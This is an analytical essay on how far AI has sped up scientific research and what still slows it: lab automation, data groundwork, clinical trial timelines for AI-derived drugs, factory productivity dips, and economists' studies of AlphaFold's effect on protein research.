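The measured savings in experiments depend heavily on the method used for comparison. In 2020 Aldair Gongora, Keith Brown and colleagues at Boston University reported in *Science Advances* on a robot that 3D-printed small structures and crushed them to find tough designs. It needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than a search over evenly spaced designs, which is a weak baseline. In 2025 Brown's group surveyed comparisons of this kind and found a median saving of about sixfold.

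### The Ginkgo result

In six months, Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues calculated the $698 from another team's paper instead of running that recipe alongside their own. They also didn't compare GPT-5 with another search method, so it's unclear how much it improved on what a standard statistical program would have found.

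Some of the saving came from using less lysate and DNA, a choice that GPT-5 did not make. These two ingredients account for over 90% of the published recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's robots put the same reduced dose of each into every well. At the published recipe's yield, the smaller doses alone would have cut the cost to about $560 a gram, achieving roughly half of the total saving. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that made more protein from less lysate.

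After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper with the published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

The winning mixture also made about ten times as much protein per litre in small tubes that people filled by hand as it did in the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues think the difference is probably due to oxygen. Robots can test thousands of mixtures in their plates, but somebody still has to check that the best ones work in the format people will use.

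OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work covered one protein and one system, and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made only six in amounts visible on a gel.

### Which experiments robots can run

Peer-reviewed successes have been similarly narrow. Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool reported in *Nature* in 2020 that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days. It varied ten ingredients and found a mixture six times as good as the starting mixtures at using light to produce hydrogen from water. In both this study and Ginkgo's, people chose the goal and supplied the ingredients, and an instrument could score each attempt soon after it finished. The A-Lab had the harder job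 of identifying what it had made, and its identifications are still disputed.

James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the experiments laboratories can automate are "mostly some chemistry experiments". Zou said that work with animals is much harder and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

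Connecting the equipment is part of the expense, because each instrument usually has its own software. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory devices. Each device gets a driver, a small program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature". Users add facts missing from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, and the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can do and its safety limits. An agent reads the file, operates the device, and can write a script for steps it needs to repeat quickly.

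According to Anthropic, this cuts the work of connecting devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to measure how responses change with dose, and worked about three times faster. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without help. These are early reports from chosen partners, without controlled comparisons, but the standard addresses a real delay. Factories have the same problem, and Fortune (2026) describes the standard as a shared language for assembly lines as well as laboratories.

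The standard doesn't yet work with devices that lack a programming interface, and better connections don't give a model a technician's judgement. When protein samples foamed at the biotech company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until researchers corrected it. The models that failed to recognise drifting pipettes in the AISLE experiments made a similar mistake.

AI companies are also building their own laboratories. Anthropic has one in the San Francisco Bay Area, which its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). The laboratory has since determined the first three-dimensional structure of a vault, a large hollow particle, from prokaryotic cells (the group that includes bacteria). Anthropic says Claude helped at every step. This is a real result, but it doesn't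 show how much faster the work went. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* reports hopes of a tenfold acceleration, but adds that this depends on how quickly people solve problems with training data. A leading developer of general models is paying for laboratory work, which is evidence against the view that such models can do without groundwork.

### Data from simulation

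When scientists know the equations that govern a system, a computer can often produce data about it faster than a laboratory can. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules. Developers can train a model on simulated results like these and then correct it with a small number of experimental ones. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites demonstrations in which a model trained on 10 million simulated materials reached 90% accuracy with only 50 experimental samples. How impressive that accuracy is depends on the difficulty of the task.

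Fifty real samples can correct a consistent error in a simulation. If the simulation overestimates the strength of every alloy by 10%, a few measurements will reveal it. But if it leaves out moisture, which weakens only certain alloys, the real samples will help only if they include those alloys tested in damp air. Simulated and real results can differ widely. In AISLE, GPT-5.5 scored far lower in the real laboratories than in a simulated one.

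Simulation therefore helps most in chemistry, materials science and parts of engineering, where most of the physics is known. Even there, Channing and Ghosh note that models trained on smooth fluid flow fail on turbulent flow. Nobody has equations that describe a whole cell, so simulated data would mostly repeat the modeller's assumptions.

### Data from old records

Old records cost less, because somebody has already paid for the experiments. But laboratories describe the same things in different ways, which makes their records hard to combine. Channing and Ghosh report that harmonising nine files from a public archive of cancer images took 329.5 hours over six months. Only 41 fields were common to at least three of the files.

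At 40 hours a week, 329.5 hours is about eight weeks of work. Much of it is matching column names, units and definitions, which suits language models. They can also extract numbers from published papers. Maciej Polak and Dane Morgan reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that GPT-4, when asked follow-up questions to check its answers, extracted materials data with close to 90% precision and recall. So about one in ten extracted values was wrong, and the model missed about one in ten of the values in the papers. Newer models probably do better. The runners-up in the Arc Institute's contest owed much of their success to combining public data sets, so this kind of work can already improve results within a single contest.

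If a paper omits the temperature of a reaction, or a laboratory never recorded its failed attempts, no model can recover the missing information, and someone has to repeat the experiment. A model that fills such gaps with plausible guesses would make the data set worse, because later users could mistake the guesses for measurements.

### Theory and algorithms

AI can also improve the methods that produce data. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a neural network that replaces an approximate part of a standard quantum-chemistry calculation. It predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms about as accurately as chemists require, using a similar amount of computation to ordinary approximations. Training it still required groundwork, but the researchers did this on computers rather than in a laboratory, by producing a large set of much more computationally intensive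 calculations.

The economist Mihai Codreanu, who co-led Google's study of AI in science, expects faster progress in fields that can "close the entire loop in silico". He tells Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that checking a model's output in physical fields often means doing the experiment.

But an accurate model doesn't necessarily supply a theory. Channing and Ghosh describe a network that predicted the paths of planets very well, although the forces researchers recovered from it did not follow Newton's law. Newton's law also works for moons, comets and spacecraft, while a network that has learned only the shapes of orbits may fail on all of them. AI's recent proofs in mathematics show that models can produce new ideas, but a physical theory also has to agree with measurements.

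### Governments and consortia building data

The largest public effort to speed up this groundwork is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2026) lists commitments from more than 15 federal agencies, along with goals that include automated laboratories, new materials and making biology "as predictable as the physical sciences".

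The sums for specific work are smaller. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, put just over $250 million from its budget into research awards, according to the American Institute of Physics. Partners promised more than $800 million, but some of that may be in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. The US National Science Foundation plans to spend $400 million over four years on a network of 20 automated laboratories, or about $5 million a year for each. At the same time, it announced over $80 million for systems to store and share scientific data, roughly a fifth of what the laboratories will get.

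Some of the deadlines are ambitious. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that they include quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. By October 2026 the mission had selected 297 projects, and 12 of them had won second-phase awards worth a total of $159 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One, at the University of California San Diego, plans to make a database of RNA structures five times as large, which is the kind of groundwork biology lacks. After one year, the mission has mainly produced awards and teams, which are little evidence of how fast the work will go. Even if productivity doubled on schedule, in late 2035, discoveries would come too late for the 2031 threshold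 for rapid progress.

The Human Cell Atlas, an international consortium with many separate funders, began in 2016 and had profiled more than 100 million cells from over 10,000 people by late 2024. In February 2025 the company now called Tahoe Therapeutics released a data set of about the same size. It records how 50 cancer cell lines responded to more than 1,000 drugs, whereas most atlases cover only undisturbed cells. Tahoe had an easier task, since cell lines grow in a dish and human tissue has to come from donors. Still, its data set shows how quickly a field can accumulate data once measurement becomes cheap. Most of the improvement came from cheaper sequencing and from growing many cell lines together, and little came from AI.

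### Whether the slowness is a choice

Channing and Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and data, argue that the main constraints on AI in science are often social and institutional. Universities hire and promote people for papers and new models, even though most models soon become outdated and a good data set can remain useful for decades. Funders seldom require common formats, so each laboratory records its data in its own way. Biologists and machine-learning researchers also want different things. A biologist may need to know why a protein is stable, while a machine-learning researcher may only want the best score.

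Standards can fail by being too elaborate. Channing and Ghosh recall that biologists replaced MAGE-ML, a flexible but complicated format for data on gene activity, with a simple spreadsheet format. They credit the success of the protein contest CASP partly to steady public funding from 1994 to 2025, which has since become less secure.

If they are right, governments and universities could shorten the groundwork by funding and rewarding it. Recent American policy has been mixed. Congresswoman Deborah Ross said the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science and terminated billions of dollars in grants, according to AIP. At another hearing, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, Scientific American reports. Zhang writes that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

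The argument relies mostly on examples, none of which measures how much faster a field would move with better incentives. Earthquake prediction shows that shared data and an organised contest are not always enough.

### The time that nobody can remove

Physical limits set a minimum time that neither money nor AI can reduce, roughly the length of one experiment multiplied by the number of rounds that have to run one after another. This minimum accounts for little of the delay in either the Ginkgo project or the work on the cancer files. Ginkgo's six rounds of 20 hours come to five days, if all the plates in a round incubate together, but the project took six months. The rest of the time went on work such as running hundreds of plates, correcting reagent stocks, ordering ingredients and improving the lysate, most of which more machines or better planning could shorten. The cancer files needed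 eight weeks of work, which also took six months, although none of it involved waiting for cells to grow.

A study of what makes mice live longer takes around three years, so three successive rounds take around nine, even if robots care for the mice. AI could reduce the number of rounds by predicting which treatments will fail. It could also look for an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that predicts lifespan. But researchers would have to follow at least one group of mice to the end of their lives to find out whether the sign is reliable.

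The fourth premise is therefore weak for work like Ginkgo's, where an experiment takes a day and a machine can score the result. A well-funded group could plausibly do the groundwork for such work in a few years. The premise is much stronger for ageing, slow diseases and the wear of long-lived equipment. Many problems fall in between, including much of cell biology. Experiments there take days or weeks, but researchers still disagree about what to measure. Faster robots can't settle that disagreement, though they can test more of the proposed measurements.

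People can also cause long delays. Agreeing on the Protein Data Bank's rules, for example, took decades. AI can convert a file to a shared format in minutes, but it can't make a company publish the file. Funders have more power over new laboratories than over old archives, because they can set conditions before they pay. NSF could require its 20 automated laboratories to publish every run, including failed ones, in one format from the first day.

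## Clinical trials and factory installation: the steps after a working model

The fifth premise in the case for gradual progress is that patients and factories may wait years to benefit from a working model, even if researchers finish the groundwork early. This holds for most new drugs until at least the early 2030s, although biology accounts for only part of the wait. In factories the delay looks more like a few years, and much of it depends on how managers organise the work.

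### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it until they have a candidate, and test the candidate in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check its safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. Finally a regulator decides whether to approve it.

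Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published the table's estimates for the first two stages in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2010. The trade group BIO calculated the others from drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Average time (years) | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, from target to candidate | 4.5 | 51% |
| Preclinical tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 69% |
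| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 91% |

The stages add up to 16 years, while Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) gives a total of 12 to 15 years. About 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts the share at 9% to 14%.

If AI halved the time for discovery and preclinical tests, the total would fall from 16 years to 13.25, or by 17%. A project started in December 2026 would reach patients in early 2040 instead of late 2042. The saving could be larger. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey of 80 industry insiders, who said AI cuts preclinical time and costs by as much as 70%. Even if AI cut the time for everything before phase 1 by 70%, the whole process would still take about 12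 years.

Faster discovery might also produce more candidates, since the same chemists could work on twice as many projects. But each candidate would still have an 8% chance of success, and somebody would have to pay for twice as many trials.

Better results in phase 2 would do more. If 40% of drugs passed instead of 29%, and nothing else changed, 100 drugs entering phase 1 would lead to 10.9 approvals instead of 7.9, an increase of 38%. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would double approvals. At a 40% pass rate, companies would have to run about 21 phase 3 trials for every 100 starting drugs instead of 15.

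These extra approvals would come nearly five years after phase 2, because the drugs must still go through phase 3 and review. The threshold for rapid benefit is a doubling of drug approvals by the end of 2031. To meet it, most of the additional drugs would have to finish phase 2 by about May 2027. Primack and Rychlewski found in September that very few AI-derived medicines had got past phase 2. Rapid benefit from new drugs by 2031 is therefore very unlikely unless phase 3 and review become much faster.

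### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test of how much time AI saves, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis.

Insilico's software ranked possible targets using data from scarred tissue, published papers, patents and maps of how proteins interact. The top candidate among the kinases and receptors was TNIK, a protein that few companies had considered for this disease. A second program generated molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the program worked from the structure of part of TNIK and proposed molecules that could bond to one spot and fill a deep pocket nearby. Chemists still had to make and test the molecules. According to Insilico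 Medicine (2026), its projects typically need 60 to 200 of them.

Insilico's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months. Insilico says this stage normally takes 2.5 to 4 years, so by its own estimate AI saved 1 to 2.5 years.

The phase 2a (early phase 2) trial involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. Researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

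That result is very uncertain because each group had only about 18 patients. The published 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. They imply a difference of roughly 119 millilitres, with a 95% interval from about −11 to 249. The drug may well work, but chance could explain the difference.

The first patient in the phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The trial will compare a year of rentosertib with a year of placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes for approval in September 2030. Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole path would take almost 11 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says "you're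 moving with the speed of traffic" after the part that AI shortened most, which took 18 months.

### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with an FDA decision expected in March 2027, may reach patients first. Nimbus, the biotech company that found it, assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer. Takeda bought the drug in 2022 in a deal worth around $6 billion.

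In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat apremilast, an older pill. Pharmaphorum reports that in a direct comparison with Sotyktu, a drug that blocks the same protein (TYK2), zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients and Sotyktu 14%.

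World Pharma Today credits AI with helping Nimbus identify the compound, but Nimbus's head of research rejects the AI label. The dispute is hard to settle because the label has no agreed definition. Software helped choose the molecule, but Nimbus already knew which protein to block, TYK2. BioPharma Dive reports that the company had worked on TYK2 for a decade, and the approval of Sotyktu in 2022 confirmed that blocking the protein could treat psoriasis.

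Approval would therefore be good evidence that computation can help chemists find a better molecule for a known target, but weak evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease. Rentosertib is a test of that harder claim, since nobody had shown that blocking TNIK helps patients.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Several AI-derived drugs have failed. DSP-1181, one of the first to enter trials, got no further than phase 1 despite a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Development of Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS also stopped after phase 1, PharmaVoice reports. Recursion cut back its drug pipeline after disappointing results from REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Schrödinger, whose simulation software helped Nimbus to find zasocitinib, abandoned its own leukaemia drug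 in 2025 after two patients died.

Recursion has had a better result with REC-4881, a drug for an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel. The drug reduced the growths by a median of 43% over three months. Takeda had made the molecule, and Recursion found a new use for it with AI.

In a field-wide count published in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 succeeded (88%), compared with 4 of 10 in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the drop. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it, which depend on its chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease.

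The 40% figure is based on only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. That range includes the industry average of 29%, which BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites from the data company PitchBook. A true rate of 40% would increase approvals by 38%, but that increase is a possibility, not a measured effect of AI.

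The phase 1 figure is based on more drugs, but they are not a random sample. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A fair comparison would be with conventional drugs for equally familiar targets. Drugs that companies drop for business reasons are also hard to classify, because outsiders often can't tell whether they would have worked.

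The newest comparison, by the health-data company IQVIA (2026), covers programmes with and without AI at small, young drug companies. Comparing companies of the same size is fairer than using the average for the whole industry. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed phase 1, which IQVIA counts as a benefit. But companies that use AI may still choose easier targets or have better scientists, and IQVIA saw the advantage in only one segment of the industry. Better predictions would still matter most in phase 2, and reliable ones would require disease models and cell data that biologists don't yet have.

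### What makes trials slow

Insilico's plan for rentosertib shows what takes time in a phase 3 trial. The timeline below begins with the actual start in September 2026 and follows Proffitt's account for the later steps.

| Step | Planned dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol all the patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for a year | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 |
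| Get the first results | November to December 2029 | 1 |
| Prepare the application | December 2029 to March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator | March to September 2030 | 6 |

Only the 12 months of treatment depend mainly on biology. Lung capacity declines slowly in this disease and varies from one measurement to the next, so the drug's effect takes time to show. Johnson (2026) reports in *ALOFT-IPF* that Bristol Myers Squibb also measured the effect of its rival drug, admilparant, after 52 weeks. Psoriasis trials can be much shorter because skin can clear within weeks.

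Recruitment takes more than twice as long as treatment. Enrolling 320 patients at 47 centres in 26 months means each centre finds about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of centres could save about a year if the new ones recruited as quickly, but it would cost more. Rival trials, such as Bristol Myers Squibb's with about 1,255 patients, also compete for the same people.

AI could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If a model predicts how each patient would fare without the drug, statisticians can remove some of the variation that has nothing to do with treatment. A prediction with a correlation of 0.5 with the actual outcome accounts for a quarter of that variation, so the trial needs about a quarter fewer patients. For rentosertib, that would mean 240 patients instead of 320 and save more than six months of recruitment. The European Medicines Agency endorsed a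 method of this kind in 2022.

So far there is little sign that trials are getting faster overall. Axios' story on OpenAI's lobbying cites an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%, but IQVIA found that total development times had grown, matching the longest of the past decade. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will probably help with statistics and writing documents for the FDA, but not with the "big stuff", such as setting up hundreds of sites and enrolling patients.

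Regulators have shortened their reviews of some drugs. The FDA aims to complete a priority review, like zasocitinib's, in six months instead of the usual ten. In 2025 it announced a voucher scheme meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. But even an instant decision would remove only 1.3 of the 16 years in the average timetable.

Trials can go much faster, as they did for the COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech gave the first volunteers their vaccine in late April 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December. The phase 3 trial enrolled more than 40,000 people in under four months. The companies ran phases in parallel and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Infections were also so common that the trial quickly had enough cases to compare, which wouldn't happen in a trial for a rare, slow lung disease.

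Companies normally wait for phase 2 results before starting phase 3 because a phase 3 trial is expensive and most drugs fail. A model that reliably predicted phase 2 results would make it less risky to overlap the phases. Better predictions could therefore shorten trials as well as raise the success rate, which weakens the fifth premise in the long run. No model yet predicts well enough for a company to rely on it this way.

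### The productivity J-curve

When factories install new technology, their output per worker often falls before rising above its starting level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph looks like the letter J.

A hypothetical plant has 100 workers who make 1,000 parts a day, or ten each. It installs an AI inspection system. Some workers leave the line to label images and check alarms, and the line sometimes stops for adjustments, so output falls to 900 parts, or nine per worker. A year later the system catches faults early, scrap has fallen and the same workers make 1,150 parts, or 11.5 each. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who described the J-curve in a 2021 paper, attribute part of the dip to accounting. The plant is building skills, data and new routines, but productivity statistics include the cost of that work and not its value.

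In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked for the pattern in American manufacturing. They worked with the US Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI had productivity 1.33 percentage points lower in the short run. But companies that expect to gain most from AI tend to adopt it first, so this comparison understates the loss. When the team corrected for this, the estimated loss grew to about 60 percentage points.

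The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The second estimate is about 45 times the first, so it depends heavily on the statistical correction, and few plants could survive a loss that large for long. Plants that used AI also had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people, which suggests that the disruption was real.

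Older businesses lost the most, and about a third of their loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, but this result covers only the plants that survived. If AI helped drive some weaker plants out of business, the later gain is larger than a typical adopter could expect.

The data also end in 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting factories and before any of them could use a modern language model. Anthropic's reports on its tools for connecting devices and drafting paperwork suggest that some steps have since become faster. But neither those reports nor Foxconn's "initial results" measure output per worker. It will take time to learn whether there is a new dip from data as thorough as the Census Bureau's, since a paper using the 2021 survey wasn't published until 2025.

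### Whether better models would shorten the dip

Better models should shorten the dip where the technology causes it. A more accurate inspection system raises fewer false alarms, a robot that learns a new task from a few examples needs less training on site, and coding agents can write the software that connects machines.

They would help less with organisational problems. A plant that stops tracking its production targets when it installs AI will lose output even if the AI is excellent. Workers also need time to learn when to trust the system, and managers have to decide who responds to an alarm and what happens to the parts already on the line. Penda's clinics in Nairobi had the same experience with the first version of their tool.

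Some delays come from having to prove that a model works, such as waiting for enough cracked parts to test a detector. Rapid improvement could even prolong the disruption if a plant replaces its model every few months and has to test each new version.

Companies building new factories can avoid part of this problem by designing the layout, data systems and jobs around AI from the start. The economic historian Paul David described a similar process in 1990: American industry made large gains from electric motors some 40 years after the first power stations, once manufacturers had built factories in which each machine had its own motor. AI needn't take that long, because much of it is software that companies can install in their existing buildings. But gains that depend on new machines and layouts will arrive only as fast as companies replace their plants.

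## How much AI has sped up research so far

The best measurements of AI's effect on research concern AlphaFold 2. DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million by July 2022, quickly enough for economists to compare what scientists did before and after. The evidence on general-purpose models is newer, and most of it comes from asking scientists how much time they save.

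### How economists measure AlphaFold's effect

Economists estimate AlphaFold's effect on research with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares proteins that AlphaFold affected a lot with proteins that it affected little. A simple comparison of research before and after 2021 would mislead, because the pandemic and better electron microscopes also changed what biologists did. Difference-in-differences uses the change in the less affected group to estimate what would have happened anyway. It assumes that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can check that directly, though similar trends before 2021 make it more plausible.

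The method measures relative change, which matters a lot when the question is about speed. The invented numbers below show two ways to get the same result.

| Papers a year | Before | After, if research grows | After, if research only moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with a known structure | 1,000 | 1,100 | 909 |
| Proteins without one | 1,000 | 1,320 | 1,091 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,420 | 2,000 |

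In both cases, research on proteins without a known structure rises by 20% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. But scientists publish 21% more papers in one case and no more in the other. A relative increase can show that AI changed what scientists study without showing that they work faster.

### More papers on less familiar proteins

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, reasoned that a structure predicted by AlphaFold 2 adds a lot to what scientists know about a protein, but little if they have already determined its structure by experiment. Only about 8% of the proteins in the database they used had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. For 546,646 proteins, they counted the papers published from 2017 to 2024 on what each protein does, how it affects disease and similar topics, excluding papers that report structures.

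After the release, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by 2024 the increase had reached 35% to 40%. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold was a cause. If it explains the whole increase, then more than a tenth of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins probably would not have been written about those proteins without it, even if scientists only switched from solved proteins to unsolved ones. But only about 2% of all the papers cited AlphaFold, so either many scientists used the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein suspect, or something else contributed to the increase.

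After AlphaFold's release, scientists kept depositing experimentally determined structures in the Protein Data Bank at almost the same rate as before, at least until early 2024, although they might have been expected to do fewer experiments. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects.

AlphaFold made one step of X-ray crystallography easier. Researchers can interpret their measurements much faster if they start from the structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold's release, just under half of the teams studying proteins with no similar structure in the archive managed to use this technique. That share then rose by 21 percentage points because teams could start from AlphaFold's prediction instead. But the number of structures did not rise. Teams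 may have been limited by crystal growth, money or staff, or they may have taken on harder proteins.

Early drug research did not move towards the newly predicted proteins either. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein and found no relative increase, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests private. A structure alone may not be enough to start a drug project, since a company also needs evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease. This seems more likely than the explanation that scientists had already worked out the structures of all the proteins that matter for drugs, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

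### More experiments on familiar proteins

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) tests whether deposits of experimental structures grew faster after 2021 for proteins that AlphaFold 2 had predicted better. It scores each of 530,495 proteins by the share of its amino acids that AlphaFold 2 placed with high confidence, and adjusts for traits such as the protein's length, its links to disease and how much attention it had already received.

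Deposits rose by 41% for a protein that AlphaFold 2 predicted confidently throughout, relative to one with no confident prediction. Follow-up deposits, which add to a protein already in the archive, rose by 64%. However, few proteins have no confident prediction, and on average 87% of a protein is predicted confidently. A more realistic comparison, between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins, gives differences of 14% for deposits and 21% for follow-up deposits.

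Deposits of structures for previously unsolved proteins fell by an estimated 31%, though part of the decline began before AlphaFold. The newly solved proteins tended to have close relatives in the archive. Structures showing a familiar protein in a new shape became 41% more common, and those with a new kind of fold became 62% less common.

These results matter for foundational work as well as for the pace of research, because today's experiments become training data for the next predictor. Models of drug binding need data such as structures of proteins in new shapes or with other molecules attached. But a predictor trained on the archive would learn less about unfamiliar kinds of protein than it could have. AI may therefore speed up one part of the foundational work while drawing effort away from another.

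The 41% figure depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw counts, deposits rose most for the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted worst. Mohnen and Gans plausibly attribute this to cryo-electron microscopy, which was improving anyway and works well on large proteins and those in cell membranes, two kinds that AlphaFold 2 predicts less confidently.

### A long decline in novelty stops

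In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) sorted 245,396 protein structures from across structural biology into groups of similar proteins. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from its group more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

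The change occurred mainly among papers that cite AlphaFold and among proteins with confident predictions, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that AlphaFold caused it. But scientists with an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use AlphaFold, so papers that cite it would contain more novel proteins even if it had not changed what anyone chose to study. A share that has fallen for years may also level off for unrelated reasons.

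The team found a similar change in papers that use structures without determining them. By 2025, the share of these papers studying genes with no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. The estimate was almost the same, 5.2 points, when the team compared them with papers that mention genes but don't use structural information. This is stronger evidence than the trend in structures, which had no comparison group.

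### Whether the three studies can all be right

Much of the conflict disappears when papers are considered separately from experimental structures. Hill and Stein found that papers moved towards less familiar proteins, as did Sun and colleagues, whereas Mohnen and Gans mainly counted structures. A biologist can use a prediction to study what an unfamiliar protein does without determining its structure experimentally, so the number of papers on such proteins can increase even if the number of first structures does not.

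The 41% increase in deposits is also a comparison between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, so the total number of deposits could have stayed flat.

The studies of structures are harder to reconcile. Mohnen and Gans removed any change that affected all proteins equally, whereas Sun and colleagues would count it. Suppose first structures rose from 100 to 130 a year among well-predicted proteins and from 100 to 150 among the rest. Researchers would be exploring more, but comparing the two groups would show a 13% relative fall for well-predicted proteins. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sun and colleagues found the change in novelty mainly among well-predicted proteins, for which Mohnen and Gans's estimate is negative.

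Some of the remaining difference between the two studies may come from differences in what they measured. Sun's team measured the share of projects that were novel, counting everything one group deposited on the same day as one project. Mohnen and Gans estimated the chance that a given protein would get its first structure. Applying both methods to the same data would show how much this matters. For now, the claim that AlphaFold broadened the range of papers has better support than any claim about the range of experiments.

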